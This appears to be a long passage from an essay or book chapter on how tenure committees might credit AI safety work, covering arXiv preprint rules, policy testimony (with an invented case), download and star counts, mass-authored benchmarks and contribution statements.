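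Referees in computer science often do this job badly. They are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have handed the task to ChatGPT that a major conference condemned the practice. Ordinary readers can sometimes do better. *Evolving Methods for Evaluating and Disseminating Computing Research* (Zorn, Conte and colleagues, 2020) describes a preprint that wrongly identified the virus behind COVID-19 as human-made. Other scientists showed within hours that it was wrong, and it was gone the next day. But Zorn and colleagues regarded this as an anecdote that didn't necessarily outweigh the drawbacks of preprints. An unusually large number of experts were also following that question, whereas a red-teaming report on one company's model may not get a single careful reader.

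A candidate who relies on public scrutiny should therefore show that it took place, using evidence such as a detailed criticism by another group followed by a corrected version of the report, rather than a large number of likes.

### What a preprint proves

Most machine learning researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive whose volunteer moderators screen submissions but don't referee them. A paper's presence there shows who wrote it and when. Two recent changes to arXiv's rules might lead a committee to think that a paper's presence there shows more than its authorship and date.

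The first dates from October 2025. *Attention Authors* (2025) requires review articles and position papers (roughly, academic opinion pieces) in computer science to pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies that language models had made easy to produce. Formally, arXiv was only enforcing an old policy, and ordinary research papers, including those on technology's effects on society, are exempt, according to The Decoder.

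This is odd for a tenure committee, because an opinion piece about AI safety that appeared in arXiv's computer science section in 2026 has probably passed peer review, while a red-teaming study posted the same day may not have. The rule also affects technical reports that mainly survey a field. If Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* were submitted today, arXiv might ask for proof of peer review first. Authors can use a university archive instead. The Stanford Digital Repository immediately gives Stanford authors a permanent identifier for such papers, though the identifier is no more evidence of quality than a Zenodo deposit is for software.

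Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle authors who use advanced AI tools. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Avasthi (2026) reported that submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold, but objected that the pace of science would now depend on how much time volunteer moderators had.

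The limit is almost no help in judging the quality of a candidate's work. Someone who submitted two papers every month could still post 144 in six years of probation. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an academic blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. Professors who submit on behalf of a whole laboratory just before a conference deadline are the most likely to notice the limit, particularly as rejected papers count towards it.

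In May 2026 arXiv announced a stricter penalty, a one-year ban for authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references, that they didn't check what a language model had written. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity experts doubted arXiv could enforce this widely. A candidate should still check every reference in a jointly written report, since a year's ban just before the tenure vote would be hard to explain.

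All this suggests that committees should give little weight to the number of preprints on a CV. But an institution can still base a serious assessment on preprints. HHMI, which employs leading biomedical scientists, many of them at universities, has accepted them in its reviews of scientists since 2017. For papers submitted from January 2026, HHMI treats the latest preprint as the official version in internal evaluations, even if a journal has since published the paper. This policy, *Immediate Access to Research*, covers HHMI's AI scientists and accepts arXiv for computer science.

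HHMI can accept preprints because experts read the papers. Under the procedure in HHMI (2019), scientists choose their five most significant papers, which can include preprints, and write a short statement on the impact of each. They then present their work and answer questions in person. HHMI's leaders make the decision with advice from expert reviewers. A university committee that only counts publications would have to adopt something like the rest of this procedure if it adopted the rule on preprints.

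HHMI's decisions don't bind the universities where its scientists work. Its policy covers original findings and new methods, which would include most evaluations and red-teaming studies, but it excludes reviews, perspectives and commentaries, so it wouldn't help with a broad technical report on AI risks. A candidate could ask the department to try HHMI's approach on a small scale. The candidate would choose one or two unrefereed reports, write half a page on what each changed, and ask the committee to have an expert read them in full.

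## Presenting testimony, advisory roles and government service

Universities usually classify testimony, advisory roles and government posts as service, and the Computing Research Association classifies advice to governments the same way. History departments have long done this too. Jim Grossman, then executive director of the American Historical Association, complained in 2023 on the association's podcast *History in Focus* that at most institutions service "counts for almost nothing, or for very little". He didn't expect to change that, but he thought historians had a better chance of showing that some of what they called service was really scholarship.

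Some policy work really is service, though. Before asking for research credit, a candidate needs to work out how much research the work contains.

### How much research the work contains

Professors are often asked to testify because of something they have already published. After a 2022 Supreme Court decision made the legality of American gun laws depend largely on historical precedent, state lawyers sought help from historians. One was Brennan Gardner Rivas, an independent scholar who wrote her dissertation on gun regulation in Texas. By early 2024 she had consulted on more than a dozen cases, according to Michigan Public (2024). If a professor had done this, the original study would already have earned the research credit, and the court work would mainly show that the study was useful. The same applies to an AI safety professor who explains a published red-teaming paper to legislators.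 The testimony belongs under service, with a sentence in the research statement about who used the paper.

Other policy work produces new findings. The CIA funds the Political Instability Task Force, whose academic members have built forecasting models at the intelligence community's request. *The Cult of the Relevant* (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2023) cites published articles that came out of such requests. In AI policy, a tenure candidate might answer a government consultation by calculating how many existing models a proposed limit on computing power would cover. That calculation is research if nobody has done it before, and the candidate can reasonably ask for research credit once a competent person has checked it.

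A professor who spends an afternoon explaining to ministers how language models work uses only general expertise. This work belongs under service because any well-informed colleague could have done it, though it may be the most useful thing the professor does all year.

A single 20-page statement might contain 15 pages of background, three on the candidate's own papers and two of new analysis. The candidate should mark the two pages of new analysis and request research credit only for those, because claiming all 20 may lead the committee to dismiss the whole document.

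### The historians' guidelines of 2023

Historians have written some of the most useful guidance on how to credit testimony. Three of their organisations adopted *Tenure, Promotion, and the Publicly Engaged Historian* (Working Group on Evaluating Public History Scholarship, 2010), a report on public history. In January 2023 the council of the American Historical Association (2023) approved *Guidelines for Broadening the Definition of Historical Scholarship*, which cover the whole discipline.

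The guidelines list testimony to Congress, expert witness testimony, briefing papers and work for regulatory agencies as possible scholarship. They also include textbooks, reference books, official histories, museum exhibitions, oral history projects, op-eds, blog posts, magazine articles, public lectures, podcasts, media appearances and historical games. The list is open-ended, and the drafters didn't claim to have solved every case. When a reporter asked about games, Grossman replied, "I have no idea how to evaluate it", but said that departments should at least consider them (Times Higher Education, *Reward historians for doing public-facing work, AHA says*, 2023).

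The association justifies the longer list by arguing that scholars should spread knowledge as well as create it. It took this idea from the Smithsonian Institution, which has pursued "the increase and diffusion of knowledge" since 1846. Rita Chin, the University of Michigan historian who chaired the drafting committee, added that the two overlap, because someone who brings together a large body of work may see patterns that nobody had noticed.

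The association says that work in a new format has to meet the same standards as a book or article, and that "not all op-eds are works of scholarship". Candidates may have to write a short memo relating the work to existing scholarship. Each university still decides how much work it expects and how good it must be.

A computer scientist should be careful about using the argument from diffusion. Grossman himself said that the quality of the laboratory work is what matters in science and engineering, and that communicating it matters less than in history. Amato and colleagues likewise wanted reviewers to look for an intellectual contribution. A candidate in a law or public policy school might persuade colleagues that a clear synthesis for legislators is scholarship, but a candidate in a computing department is safer relying on the new analysis.

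Post-hoc review, which the guidelines recommend for work that no journal has refereed, is easier to adopt. Grossman compared it to book reviewing, in which experts also judge a finished work. He noted that expert witnesses usually submit written testimony, so reviewers have a text to read. The guidelines ask departments to advise candidates on preparing for this review, to allow extra time for it and to consider doing it in stages.

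Melissa Feinberg, who chaired the history department at Rutgers University in New Brunswick, had doubts about this. She noted that in an ordinary tenure case, outside experts assess publications that have already been peer reviewed. Work reviewed only after release could therefore receive one expert check instead of the two a journal article receives. A department can avoid this by arranging the post-hoc review well before it requests external letters, and with different reviewers, but it then has to find more people. About 25 department chairs attended an online meeting that the association held soon after approving the guidelines. All were pleased with the change, but many worried about finding reviewers, who are already scarce.

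### The five headings applied to an invented case

The association proposed five headings for these reviews, and departments can combine and weigh the headings as they see fit. The hypothetical case of Ruth Hallam, an assistant professor of computer science, shows how they might apply to testimony about AI.

In March 2029 Hallam testifies to a state senate committee about an invented bill. The bill would let a company release a model that gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 percent of 1,000 test prompts, each tried once. Nine pages of her 14-page written statement summarise two of her papers. The other five contain a new calculation. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, a user who tried ten times would get at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. The senators amend the bill to require ten attempts at each prompt.

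1. **Genre and dissemination.** Candidates explain what form the work takes, how it circulates and why that form suits it. Hallam's statement is on the legislature's website. She chose testimony because the senators were due to vote in six weeks, much too soon for a journal to referee a paper.
2. **Argument and documentation.** Candidates must show their sources and deal with evidence against their view. If the format leaves no room for citations, they have to share the sources with reviewers. Hallam supplies her references and code. A careful reviewer objects that the model might answer the same ten prompts every time and always refuse the other 990, in which case ten attempts would still give a figure of 1 percent. Hallam should have presented 9.6 percent as the top of a range.
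3. **Impact and influence.** Candidates state the basis for any claim of influence and explain why it reflects scholarly influence. Hallam can cite the amendment and a committee report that repeats her calculation. She can't claim to have caused the change alone, because two other witnesses asked for repeated testing.
4. **Current and future trajectory.** Candidates with a continuing project describe its state at the start and end of the review period and account for the new work in between. Hallam has since measured the effect on six models and submitted the results to a conference. If the paper is accepted, the committee should avoid crediting the same finding twice.
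5. **Collaboration.** Candidates describe how the group worked and what they did themselves. A doctoral student wrote Hallam's code, and a lawyer at a non-profit organisation checked her reading of the bill.

On this record, a committee could reasonably give Hallam some research credit for the five new pages, though less than for a refereed paper, and service credit for appearing. The nine pages of summary add nothing to the research credit her two papers have already earned. The reviewer's objection under the second heading is the most valuable part of the exercise, because the committee can learn from it, but not from the amendment, that the senators accepted a figure that was too simple.

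### How history departments responded

Grossman said that critics raised three worries while the association was preparing the guidelines. Some feared that if certain work no longer counted as service, the remaining service would look even less important. Others expected standards to fall, or thought that junior historians would have to produce podcasts and op-eds as well as a book. He replied that some historians had already earned tenure with a body of articles instead of a book, that review after the fact would protect quality, and that the association was offering new possibilities without adding requirements. His reply on standards is stronger than his reply on workload, because the association can't stop departments from expecting more.

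Other critics thought the association had done too little. An essay excerpted by History News Network, *AHA's "New" Standards for "Scholarship" are Too Little, Too Late*, called the change grudging and predicted it would matter little in such a hierarchical field. The medieval historians Perry and Gabriele (2023), in *Defining Historical Scholarship*, were much more positive. They had often heard that public work can't count because nobody reviews it, and thought review after the fact answered that objection.

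Early responses from departments were cautious. Michigan and Indiana University Bloomington told reporters they had already begun to consider a wider range of work. The University of South Carolina was revising its rules and considering the guidelines. Feinberg wanted Rutgers to discuss them but pointed out that higher levels at the university make the final decision. Mark Bradley, editor of the *American Historical Review*, had heard the opposite concern from five institutions in a programme on public work in the humanities. Their deans and provosts saw no problem with crediting such work, but department chairs said some of their colleagues weren't ready. In Sean Takats's case, the department was unanimous and the doubts came from the college committee, so a candidate can't assume that either level will be easier to persuade.

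Two years later, a panel at the American Historical Association's January 2025 meeting brought together historians who did these kinds of work and others who were deciding whether and how to write the guidelines into department or college rules. At the same meeting, Kerry (2025), in *Why the AHA's Guidelines for Broadening the Definition of Historical Scholarship*, argued that history departments still relied on narrow standards. Another panel, at the January 2026 meeting, covered what departments had done and offered advice for tenure-track professors. No one appears to have counted the departments that have changed their rules.

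Florida State University, which sent a historian to the 2026 panel, gives this work only partial credit. Its *Bylaws for the Department of History* (2025) recognise reports for government bodies and advice to government agencies as "community engaged research". For tenure, a candidate still needs a book, at least in page proofs, and three units of progress on a second project. Significant community engaged research can supply some of those units, but it can't replace the book. For promotion to full professor, it can count towards a body of work equal to a second book or to six to eight refereed articles. The department last revised these standards in August 2023, seven months after the association approved its guidelines. However, the standards cite the older statement from 2010, as updated in 2017, so they are poor evidence that the 2023 guidelines changed anything.

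The University of Arizona's *Department Promotion & Tenure Guidelines* are similar. They require a single-authored monograph for tenure. Candidates for full professor can submit films, podcasts, exhibitions and public history projects, and a community organisation's board may act as reviewer. Consulting and work with agencies or commissions still count as service for these candidates. Both departments give the most freedom to people who already have tenure, although Chin had hoped to open these options to younger scholars.

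### Sociology and international relations

In *What Counts?*, a subcommittee of the American Sociological Association (McCall, Hetland and colleagues, 2016) suggested that committees judge public communication by its type of content, its rigour and quality, and its public impact. The types of content include original research, synthesis, opinion and the application of research in law or policy, such as a policy brief, and the subcommittee didn't think original work always deserved more credit. It cared most about whether a piece rests firmly on sociological research and theory, and by that standard Hallam's nine pages of summary would do well.

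The sociologists also recommended letters from policymakers, community groups and others whom the work had affected, and suggested that these could even serve as a form of peer review after publication. The historians were more wary of such evidence. An official's letter can establish that a ministry used a calculation, but not that the calculation was right, unless the official is also an expert. A committee should therefore use such letters as evidence under the historians' third heading and find a specialist to assess the second.

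McCall and colleagues said departments could either credit public engagement under the existing headings or create a fourth heading for it. A fourth heading would make the work more visible, but it might not help much with tenure if, as at Colorado Springs, work under that heading can't earn the rating that decides the case.

International relations is unusual in having survey evidence on how much policy work is worth. *Policy-Relevant Publications and Tenure Decisions in International Relations* (Maliniak, Peterson and Tierney, 2018) reports a 2014 survey that asked scholars to rate other publications against an article in a top peer-reviewed journal, which was set at 100. Of the 4,123 scholars identified in the United States, 1,620 responded. They thought that their own institutions valued a policy report at slightly more than 50 and that the discipline should value it at about 75. For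 an op-ed or magazine article, the corresponding figures were slightly more than 25 and above 33.

Adding these numbers up would be misleading. Maliniak and colleagues warned that respondents who rated a top blog post at 26 wouldn't necessarily choose someone with four more posts over someone with one more top article. The figures are better evidence that scholars want policy work to count for more than they think it currently does. This gap was widest at research universities, where professors also valued policy work least.

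Hendrix and colleagues found a similar gap when they surveyed scholars in autumn 2019. Only 31 percent agreed that their university valued policy engagement in tenure and promotion, while 63 percent said that it should. Of the 5,251 scholars contacted, 971 (about 18 percent) answered at least one question. People who like policy work were more likely to respond. About 21 percent of respondents had written for *The Monkey Cage*, a political science blog, compared with 12 percent of the whole group. The researchers reweighted the data to correct for this and reached similar conclusions.

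Policy work gets little credit in tenure decisions, even though most professors say they want it to count and the same professors vote on tenure. Maliniak and colleagues suggested that many of them wrongly believe their colleagues disagree. If so, a department might change its practice after one frank discussion. But supporting policy work in a survey is easy, and in a real tenure case the same person may have to defend a thin publication list to a dean.

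Support may also be weaker in computing. Among scholars who mainly use quantitative methods, and so perhaps resemble computer scientists more closely, 55 percent wanted their university to value policy engagement, compared with 66 percent of those who mainly use qualitative methods. International relations scholars also study governments, which most computer scientists don't.

Moving to a policy school may not solve the problem. *Policy School Deans Want It All* (2022) surveyed deans of international affairs schools and chairs of the top 50 American political science departments. Both groups wanted publications in leading journals and university presses. The deans also wanted policy and public engagement, which adds to a professor's work without reducing the publishing expected.

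### Leave and the tenure clock

A government post takes far more time than testimony and often gives a candidate less to show a tenure committee. Hendrix and colleagues classed full-time policy positions as taking a lot of time and offering little opportunity to claim credit. Only 19 percent of their respondents had held such a position in a government agency, think tank or similar organisation, while 63 percent had written op-eds or blog posts.

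Some of the academics who joined government AI bodies were already well established. Yarin Gal was an associate professor when he joined Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. Rob Reich had long been a professor of political science at Stanford when he was a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Neither was on an American tenure clock at the time, so their experience is little guide to the risk for an assistant professor.

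An American professor can often join a federal agency without resigning. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow a university employee for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more, while the university remains the employer. The law doesn't cover the tenure clock. Under the AAUP's recommended regulations, a scholarly leave of up to a year counts toward the probationary period unless the professor and the university agree otherwise in writing when the leave is granted. A university might not regard a government post as scholarly leave, so the professor needs a written answer about the tenure clock before accepting.

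Whether the tenure clock stops during government leave could matter a great deal to an assistant professor who starts in September 2026 and releases a safety benchmark in May 2028. Suppose she works for a government institute from September 2028 to August 2029. Her mid-term review, due in spring 2029, falls during the leave. If the clock keeps running, her department still requests external letters in summer 2031. She could have had decisions from four rounds of NeurIPS by then, from 2027 to 2030, but she will probably miss the 2029 round and will have only about nine months after her return to prepare for the 2030 round.

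If the university stops the clock for a year, the letters go out in summer 2032 and she can use the 2031 round to make up for the one she missed. But by that July, on the earlier estimate, her benchmark will have been saturated for 26 to 32 months instead of 14 to 20. Outside experts may also see that she started in 2026 and expect six years of papers. When the department requests letters, it should state that one year doesn't count and ask the experts to judge her on five.

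At the same time, she should settle when the mid-term review will take place, who will supervise her doctoral students, and whether the criteria in force before the leave will still apply afterwards. The government employer also needs to tell her what she may publish. A year that produces one public paper on testing methods will be much easier to explain than a year of confidential memos.

Part-time work on a public report avoids most of these problems. Hoda Heidari was an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University when she helped write the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts produced under the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025. The report comes much closer to Shulman's tests than private advice does, because it is public and a panel of advisers nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations commented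 on it. But it summarises existing research, so a committee that accepts synthesis as scholarship could credit a contributor under research, while one that looks only for new findings would probably choose service. The contributor would also need to document which parts they wrote, because the report lists its writers as a group.

### Influence, quality and politics

Policy influence is a poor measure of scholarly quality. The American Historical Association acknowledges in its guidelines that public work may owe its influence to marketing, sensational presentation, money or an appeal to prejudice. In AI policy, a legislator may quote a professor because the testimony was sound, or because it supported a bill the legislator had already written. Later citations in policy documents have the same weakness.

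The association recommends investigating how the influence came about and holding the work to the usual scholarly standards. This is sensible, but it means that influence adds little to the case for weak work and matters most once reviewers agree that the analysis is good. Hallam's amendment shows that legislators used her calculation, but how far they should have trusted it is clear only from the reviewer's objection. Judging the analysis first is also a matter of responsibility. In the survey by Hendrix and colleagues, 87 percent agreed that scholars are at least partly responsible for the effects of policies adopted on their recommendation.

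Another worry is that policy-engaged scholars distort their views to please policy audiences. About 36 percent of respondents feared that their colleagues do this, while 29 percent did not. Fewer than 5 percent admitted holding back or softening their own views because a sponsor might disapprove. People probably overestimate how much others distort their views and understate how much they do it themselves, but the survey can't show how much each tendency contributes to the gap. A candidate can reduce suspicion by disclosing who paid for the work and including a finding, if there is one, that was unwelcome to the people who asked for the work.

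Committees may also reward or punish candidates for the position they took, since testimony usually helps one side. The state lawyers who sought out Rivas were defending gun laws, and a colleague who opposes those laws might find it hard to judge such work fairly. McCall and colleagues warned that public work can expose scholars, especially women and minorities, to harassment and even job loss, and they asked departments to protect these scholars.

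Universities have political interests that can conflict with their faculty's testimony. In 2021 the University of Florida refused to let three political scientists testify as paid experts against a state voting law, saying that opposing the state would harm the university. It reversed the decision after public criticism, and in January 2022 a federal judge ordered it to stop enforcing the policy behind the refusal while a lawsuit continued. The dispute concerned permission to testify, not tenure, but an assistant professor at a public university could easily conclude from it that criticising the state's AI policy is risky.

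Ignoring policy work altogether, as some academics recommend, would protect junior professors from having to take public positions, but it wouldn't remove politics from the decision, because committee members could still learn candidates' views from the news. It would also deny people like Hallam credit for analysis that specialists can check. They can verify her calculation whether or not they like the bill, although her advice to pass it is partly a political judgement.

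A fairer rule is to send reviewers the analysis and ask them to disregard the recommendation. The department can choose one reviewer who supports the policy and one who opposes it. Committee members can ask themselves whether they would give the same credit to equally careful testimony for the other side. These steps are imperfect because politics also affects which questions a scholar studies. Candidates should therefore be free to leave testimony out of the dossier, and the committee should then judge only the work they submitted.

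## Documenting use and the candidate's own share

Ruth Hallam could point to the amended bill to show that senators had used her calculation. People who use a benchmark or a software library usually leave weaker evidence, such as a citation, a download or a star on a website. The candidate has to turn that evidence into a claim a committee can check and, for joint work, show who did which part.

### Citations to papers and to artifacts

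Committees are most familiar with citations to the paper that describes an artifact. These show that other authors knew about the work and thought it worth mentioning, but not that anyone used it. A citation database counts equally a paper that lists a safety benchmark among earlier work, one that reports results from running it, and one that criticizes its questions.

The candidate can estimate how many citing papers used a benchmark by reading a random sample of them. For example, if a benchmark paper has 300 outside citations and 18 of 50 sampled papers report results on the benchmark, that 36 percent suggests about 108 of the 300 do, with a margin of error from roughly 70 to 145. A committee learns more from "About 100 papers report results on this benchmark, judging from a random sample" than from "300 citations", and a sceptical member can repeat the exercise.

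Citations to the dataset or software itself are stronger evidence of use than citations to the paper about it, because few people cite a specific version of a program they haven't run. But many users don't cite the dataset or software directly. A full-text search for its name finds some of these uses, unless the name is an ordinary word, like Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Adding the two citation counts together would count some works twice, because some authors cite both the paper and the dataset or software.

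### What a download count contains

Most Python users install software from the Python Package Index (PyPI). PyPI doesn't display download counts, partly because they are "highly inaccurate", according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. Pip, the standard installer, keeps a copy of each package on the user's computer, so reinstalling the same version may add nothing to the count.

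Automated downloads push the count up. Some organisations run mirrors, which are copies of the whole index, and an active mirror downloads every new release whether or not anyone wants it. According to PyPI Stats, a website that reports download figures, mirrors may hide some users of popular packages while inflating the counts of little-used ones. Many software teams also use continuous integration (CI), which automatically installs a project's packages and reruns its tests whenever someone changes the code.

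Estève, in *PyPI in the face*, broke down the downloads of skore, a young package for machine learning projects:

| Installer | March 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| pip, the standard installer | 306 | 1,811 |
| uv, a newer installer | 336 | 814 |
| bandersnatch, a mirroring program | 771 | 513 |
| requests, a library for scripts | 402 | 78 |
| Web browser | 226 | 196 |
| Not recorded | 173 | 258 |
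| Total | 2,214 | 3,670 |

Suppose an assistant professor had written skore. The download figures are real. The package had 2,214 downloads in March, but pip and uv account for only 642 of them, or 29 percent. Some of the 642 probably came from CI. Estève put the CI share at 10 to 15 percent for scikit-learn, a very popular machine learning library. One participant in *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*, a discussion among Python developers, reported 10 to 30 percent for the web software Wagtail and 20 to 50 percent for FastAPI. If we assume that skore's share was between 10 and 50 percent, then between 321 and 578 of the 642 downloads did not come from CI.

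Even downloads without a continuous integration (CI) label don't correspond to individual users. Someone who installs the package on three computers counts three times, and a cloud server that rebuilds itself every night may add an unlabeled download each time. Scikit-learn has about 100 million downloads a month, while its website has 1.2 million visitors. Experienced developers get these figures wrong too. One participant in the discussion recalled that CI made up more than 80 percent of PyPI's traffic, but the slide from his own talk gave 27 percent.

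Filtering downloads by installer can also help a candidate. Skore's total downloads rose by 66 percent between March and June, while downloads through pip and uv roughly quadrupled. A careful dossier might report the installer figures along with papers that used the package, which would be the strongest evidence, as in this example, whose last sentence is invented: "In June 2025, the two main installers accounted for about 2,600 of the package's 3,700 downloads, up from about 640 in March. Some of these installations were automatic, and I can't tell how many people they represent. Three outside research groups used the package in the papers listed below."

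Hugging Face, a site where many AI researchers share data, counts all downloads of a dataset from one internet address within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. A laboratory that reloads a benchmark every night can therefore add 365 downloads a year, while 30 students who download it from a shared address during the same class may add one. The site changed its method in September 2024, so candidates shouldn't present figures from before and after that date as one trend. Its ordinary figures also include repeat downloads by the same user, and publishers need a paid add-on to count unique downloaders, according to *Publisher Analytics*. Some research archives instead report views and downloads to DataCite under the COUNTER rules, a shared standard that makes counts from different archives easier to compare.

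### Stars for sale

Software developers store and share code on GitHub, where users can give a project a star. Barker and colleagues pointed out that people use stars to bookmark a project or thank its developers, and that some projects buy them.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) measured how common fake stars are. The team searched GitHub's public records for accounts that starred one project and did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same projects at about the same times. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars between July 2019 and December 2024. Because fake accounts sometimes star innocent projects as cover, the team kept only projects with a large, sudden burst of suspicious stars, which left 18,617 projects. The problem grew rapidly in 2024, and in July of that year about 17 percent of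 the projects that gained 50 or more stars showed signs of a fake-star campaign.

Most of these projects probably spread malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. About 90 percent had disappeared from GitHub by the time the team checked, compared with 5 percent of ordinary projects, which is good evidence that the method works. But about 17 percent of the surviving projects that the team classified were about AI, and many of those accompanied academic papers.

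A committee shouldn't accuse a candidate based on this kind of evidence. As He and colleagues noted, even a method that was right 99 percent of the time would wrongly flag about 180 projects, and star patterns alone don't justify disciplinary action. It is safer to give stars almost no weight for any candidate.

Fake popularity doesn't seem to bring real users either. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, asked people they knew to star 100 new Python packages, and bought 50 more stars each for 25 of them. They found no detectable effect on downloads over the following months. In a second experiment, they used a script to download each of 4,814 packages 100 times. These looked like human downloads in PyPI's records, so removing mirrors and known bots, as in the skore example, would not have caught them. Again, later downloads didn't detectably increase. Both interventions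 were small, so a larger campaign might still work, but a committee can't assume that a project with many stars or downloads has many users.

Dependent projects, which need the candidate's package in order to run, are better evidence because someone has built on the work. He and colleagues found that 70 percent of packages linked to suspected star campaigns had no other package depending on them. But public counts omit companies' private projects, and AI agents can now produce a plausible dependent project in minutes. A single popular dependent can also inflate download counts. Estève gave the example of six, a package that helps code run on both Python 2 and Python 3. It was still among the 20 most downloaded packages in 2025, largely because a widely used date library requires it. A candidate should name two or three dependent projects and explain what each uses the package for.

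### Adoption by companies and governments

A committee can usually learn more from a named organisation's decision to use a benchmark than from any count. When AI companies release a new model, they often publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks that includes benchmark scores. Governments publish similar results. The US AI Safety Institute, for example, used Cybench when it tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

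These documents prove that the organisation ran the benchmark, but not that the score affected any decision. Companies also have an incentive to report benchmarks on which their models do well. The candidate should quote the passage in which the organisation explains what it did with the result. If there isn't one, the dossier should claim only that the organisation ran the benchmark. Adoption by a regulator needs similar care, because a rule can keep requiring a benchmark long after every new model passes it.

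The commercial database Overton tracks citations of research in policy documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks. It counts a passing footnote in a think tank's report the same as a reference that a ministry used to justify a rule, and it doesn't cover private briefings. Candidates may also have written some of the documents that cite them. Someone who contributed to the International AI Safety Report, for instance, should leave out its references to their own papers or disclose the connection.

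### Who wrote Humanity's Last Exam

All these measures describe the work as a whole, which is a problem when hundreds of people produced it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It offered co-authorship to anyone who wrote an accepted question, and prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

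Getting a question accepted took some skill. It had to be original and have a clear answer that nobody could quickly find online. Several leading AI models had to get it wrong, and it then had to pass two rounds of human review. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models got about 13,000 of these wrong, and those went to reviewers. Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions contributed.

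The author list separates the organising team from the question writers, late contributors and auditors. It marks four organisers as co-first authors and three as senior authors, and ranks the question writers by how many of their questions were accepted. They averaged about two and a half questions each, and a single question makes up 0.04 percent of the public test.

A chemist who wrote one question for a benchmark and an organiser who designed its review process can both truthfully list the paper on a CV. A policy that only counts papers would give them the same credit. Under Colorado Springs' citation rule, 300 citations could make the chemist's one question count as about nine papers, unless the department adjusts for authorship. The organiser can reasonably present the benchmark as a major research project. The chemist should write "contributed one of 2,500 questions", and a committee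 should treat it as a small contribution.

### Contribution statements

A contribution statement is a short account of what the candidate did in joint work. Many journals use the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard list of 14 roles, which fall roughly into three groups:

- **planning and management:** conceptualisation, methodology, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition
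- **carrying out the research:** investigation, resources, data curation, software, formal analysis and validation
- **presenting it:** visualisation, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing.

Authors can also state whether their part in each role was leading, equal or supporting. The roles suit a benchmark fairly well. Data curation includes maintaining data for later use, so authors can list upkeep under it even if the department classes that work as service. Writing test questions and red-teaming have no separate role, and authors would probably list both under investigation.

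CRediT describes the kind of work someone did, but not how much or how well. Forty people may share one role, and a doctoral student may not want to dispute a professor's claim to have led the project. The candidate should therefore add a few sentences saying exactly what they did and ask a co-author to confirm them. For a hypothetical benchmark with 14 authors, the statement might read: "I proposed the definition of deception, designed the scoring rule and wrote 120 of the 600 tasks. A doctoral student wrote the software. Two co-authors recruited the human judges."

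Few universities explain how they turn a contribution statement into credit. Monash Business School has a rule for papers with unusually many authors. As a guide, this means six or more for journals on a list that Australian business schools use. An author can submit a contribution statement, and a three-person subcommittee awards points for the author's intellectual contribution.

The subcommittee can award full points for a paper with seven authors if it is an ordinary collaboration. In three kinds of mass collaboration, an author can get some points only for a very strong contribution to the whole publication. These are encyclopaedic reviews in which each author writes a section, large replications of well-known studies, and projects in which many teams test the same hypothesis on the same data.

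Humanity's Last Exam most resembles the encyclopaedic review, because each contributor supplied a small, separate piece. If the rule applied, the chemist would probably get nothing and a lead organiser might get partial points. But the rule doesn't apply to publications in health, medicine, science, technology, engineering and mathematics, where large teams are normal and Monash follows the discipline's own norms. A machine learning benchmark would presumably be exempt even if one of its authors taught in the business school.

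The exemption makes sense for a paper with eight authors, a common number in machine learning, but it doesn't settle how much credit one of a thousand authors should get. A computing department could use the Monash procedure with a much higher threshold, such as 30 authors.

*The Science and Practice of Team Science*, a 2025 National Academies report, proposed broader changes. Deborah DiazGranados, a member of its committee, summarised them at the National Academies workshop on researcher assessment. The report recommended that promotion criteria recognise essential team roles, such as methodologist and mentor, and that journals adopt standard credit policies. It also called for research on ways to measure a team's shared leadership and collective achievement. Criteria that name team roles would help the person who keeps a benchmark's data correct. Team-level measures would help less with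 tenure, because a tenure committee still has to decide about one member of the team.

### Narrative and annotated CVs

A narrative CV gives candidates more room to explain how their work has been used and what they contributed to it. It supplements the usual lists of publications and jobs with written accounts of a researcher's contributions (Kaltenbrunner, Woods and Varga, 2024, *Taming complexity*). European funders and universities have recently begun to use the format, often before testing it, according to *Narrative CV*, a page from CoARA, a coalition for assessment reform. The tests described on that page include surveys of applicants and reviewers, which can show whether people like the format but not whether it changes decisions.

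Varga and Kaltenbrunner's *RoRI NARRATIVES project* (2025) outlined a study of grant panels at Dutch, Swiss and German funders over two rounds, using observation, interviews and a sample of CVs. The Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA, 2024) published findings from panels that used narrative CVs. Some reviewers gradually broadened their ideas of excellence during the meetings, and one offered to raise a candidate's score after admitting to having been "a bit too harsh". Others held more firmly to traditional publication criteria.

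The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* reports that applicants and external reviewers generally supported the standardised CV. Panel members were less convinced, and there was some reluctance to judge people without a publication list. The format may affect some judgements, but panels with ordinary CVs may also change their minds during discussion. A convincing test would give reviewers the same candidates in one format or the other, assigned at random.

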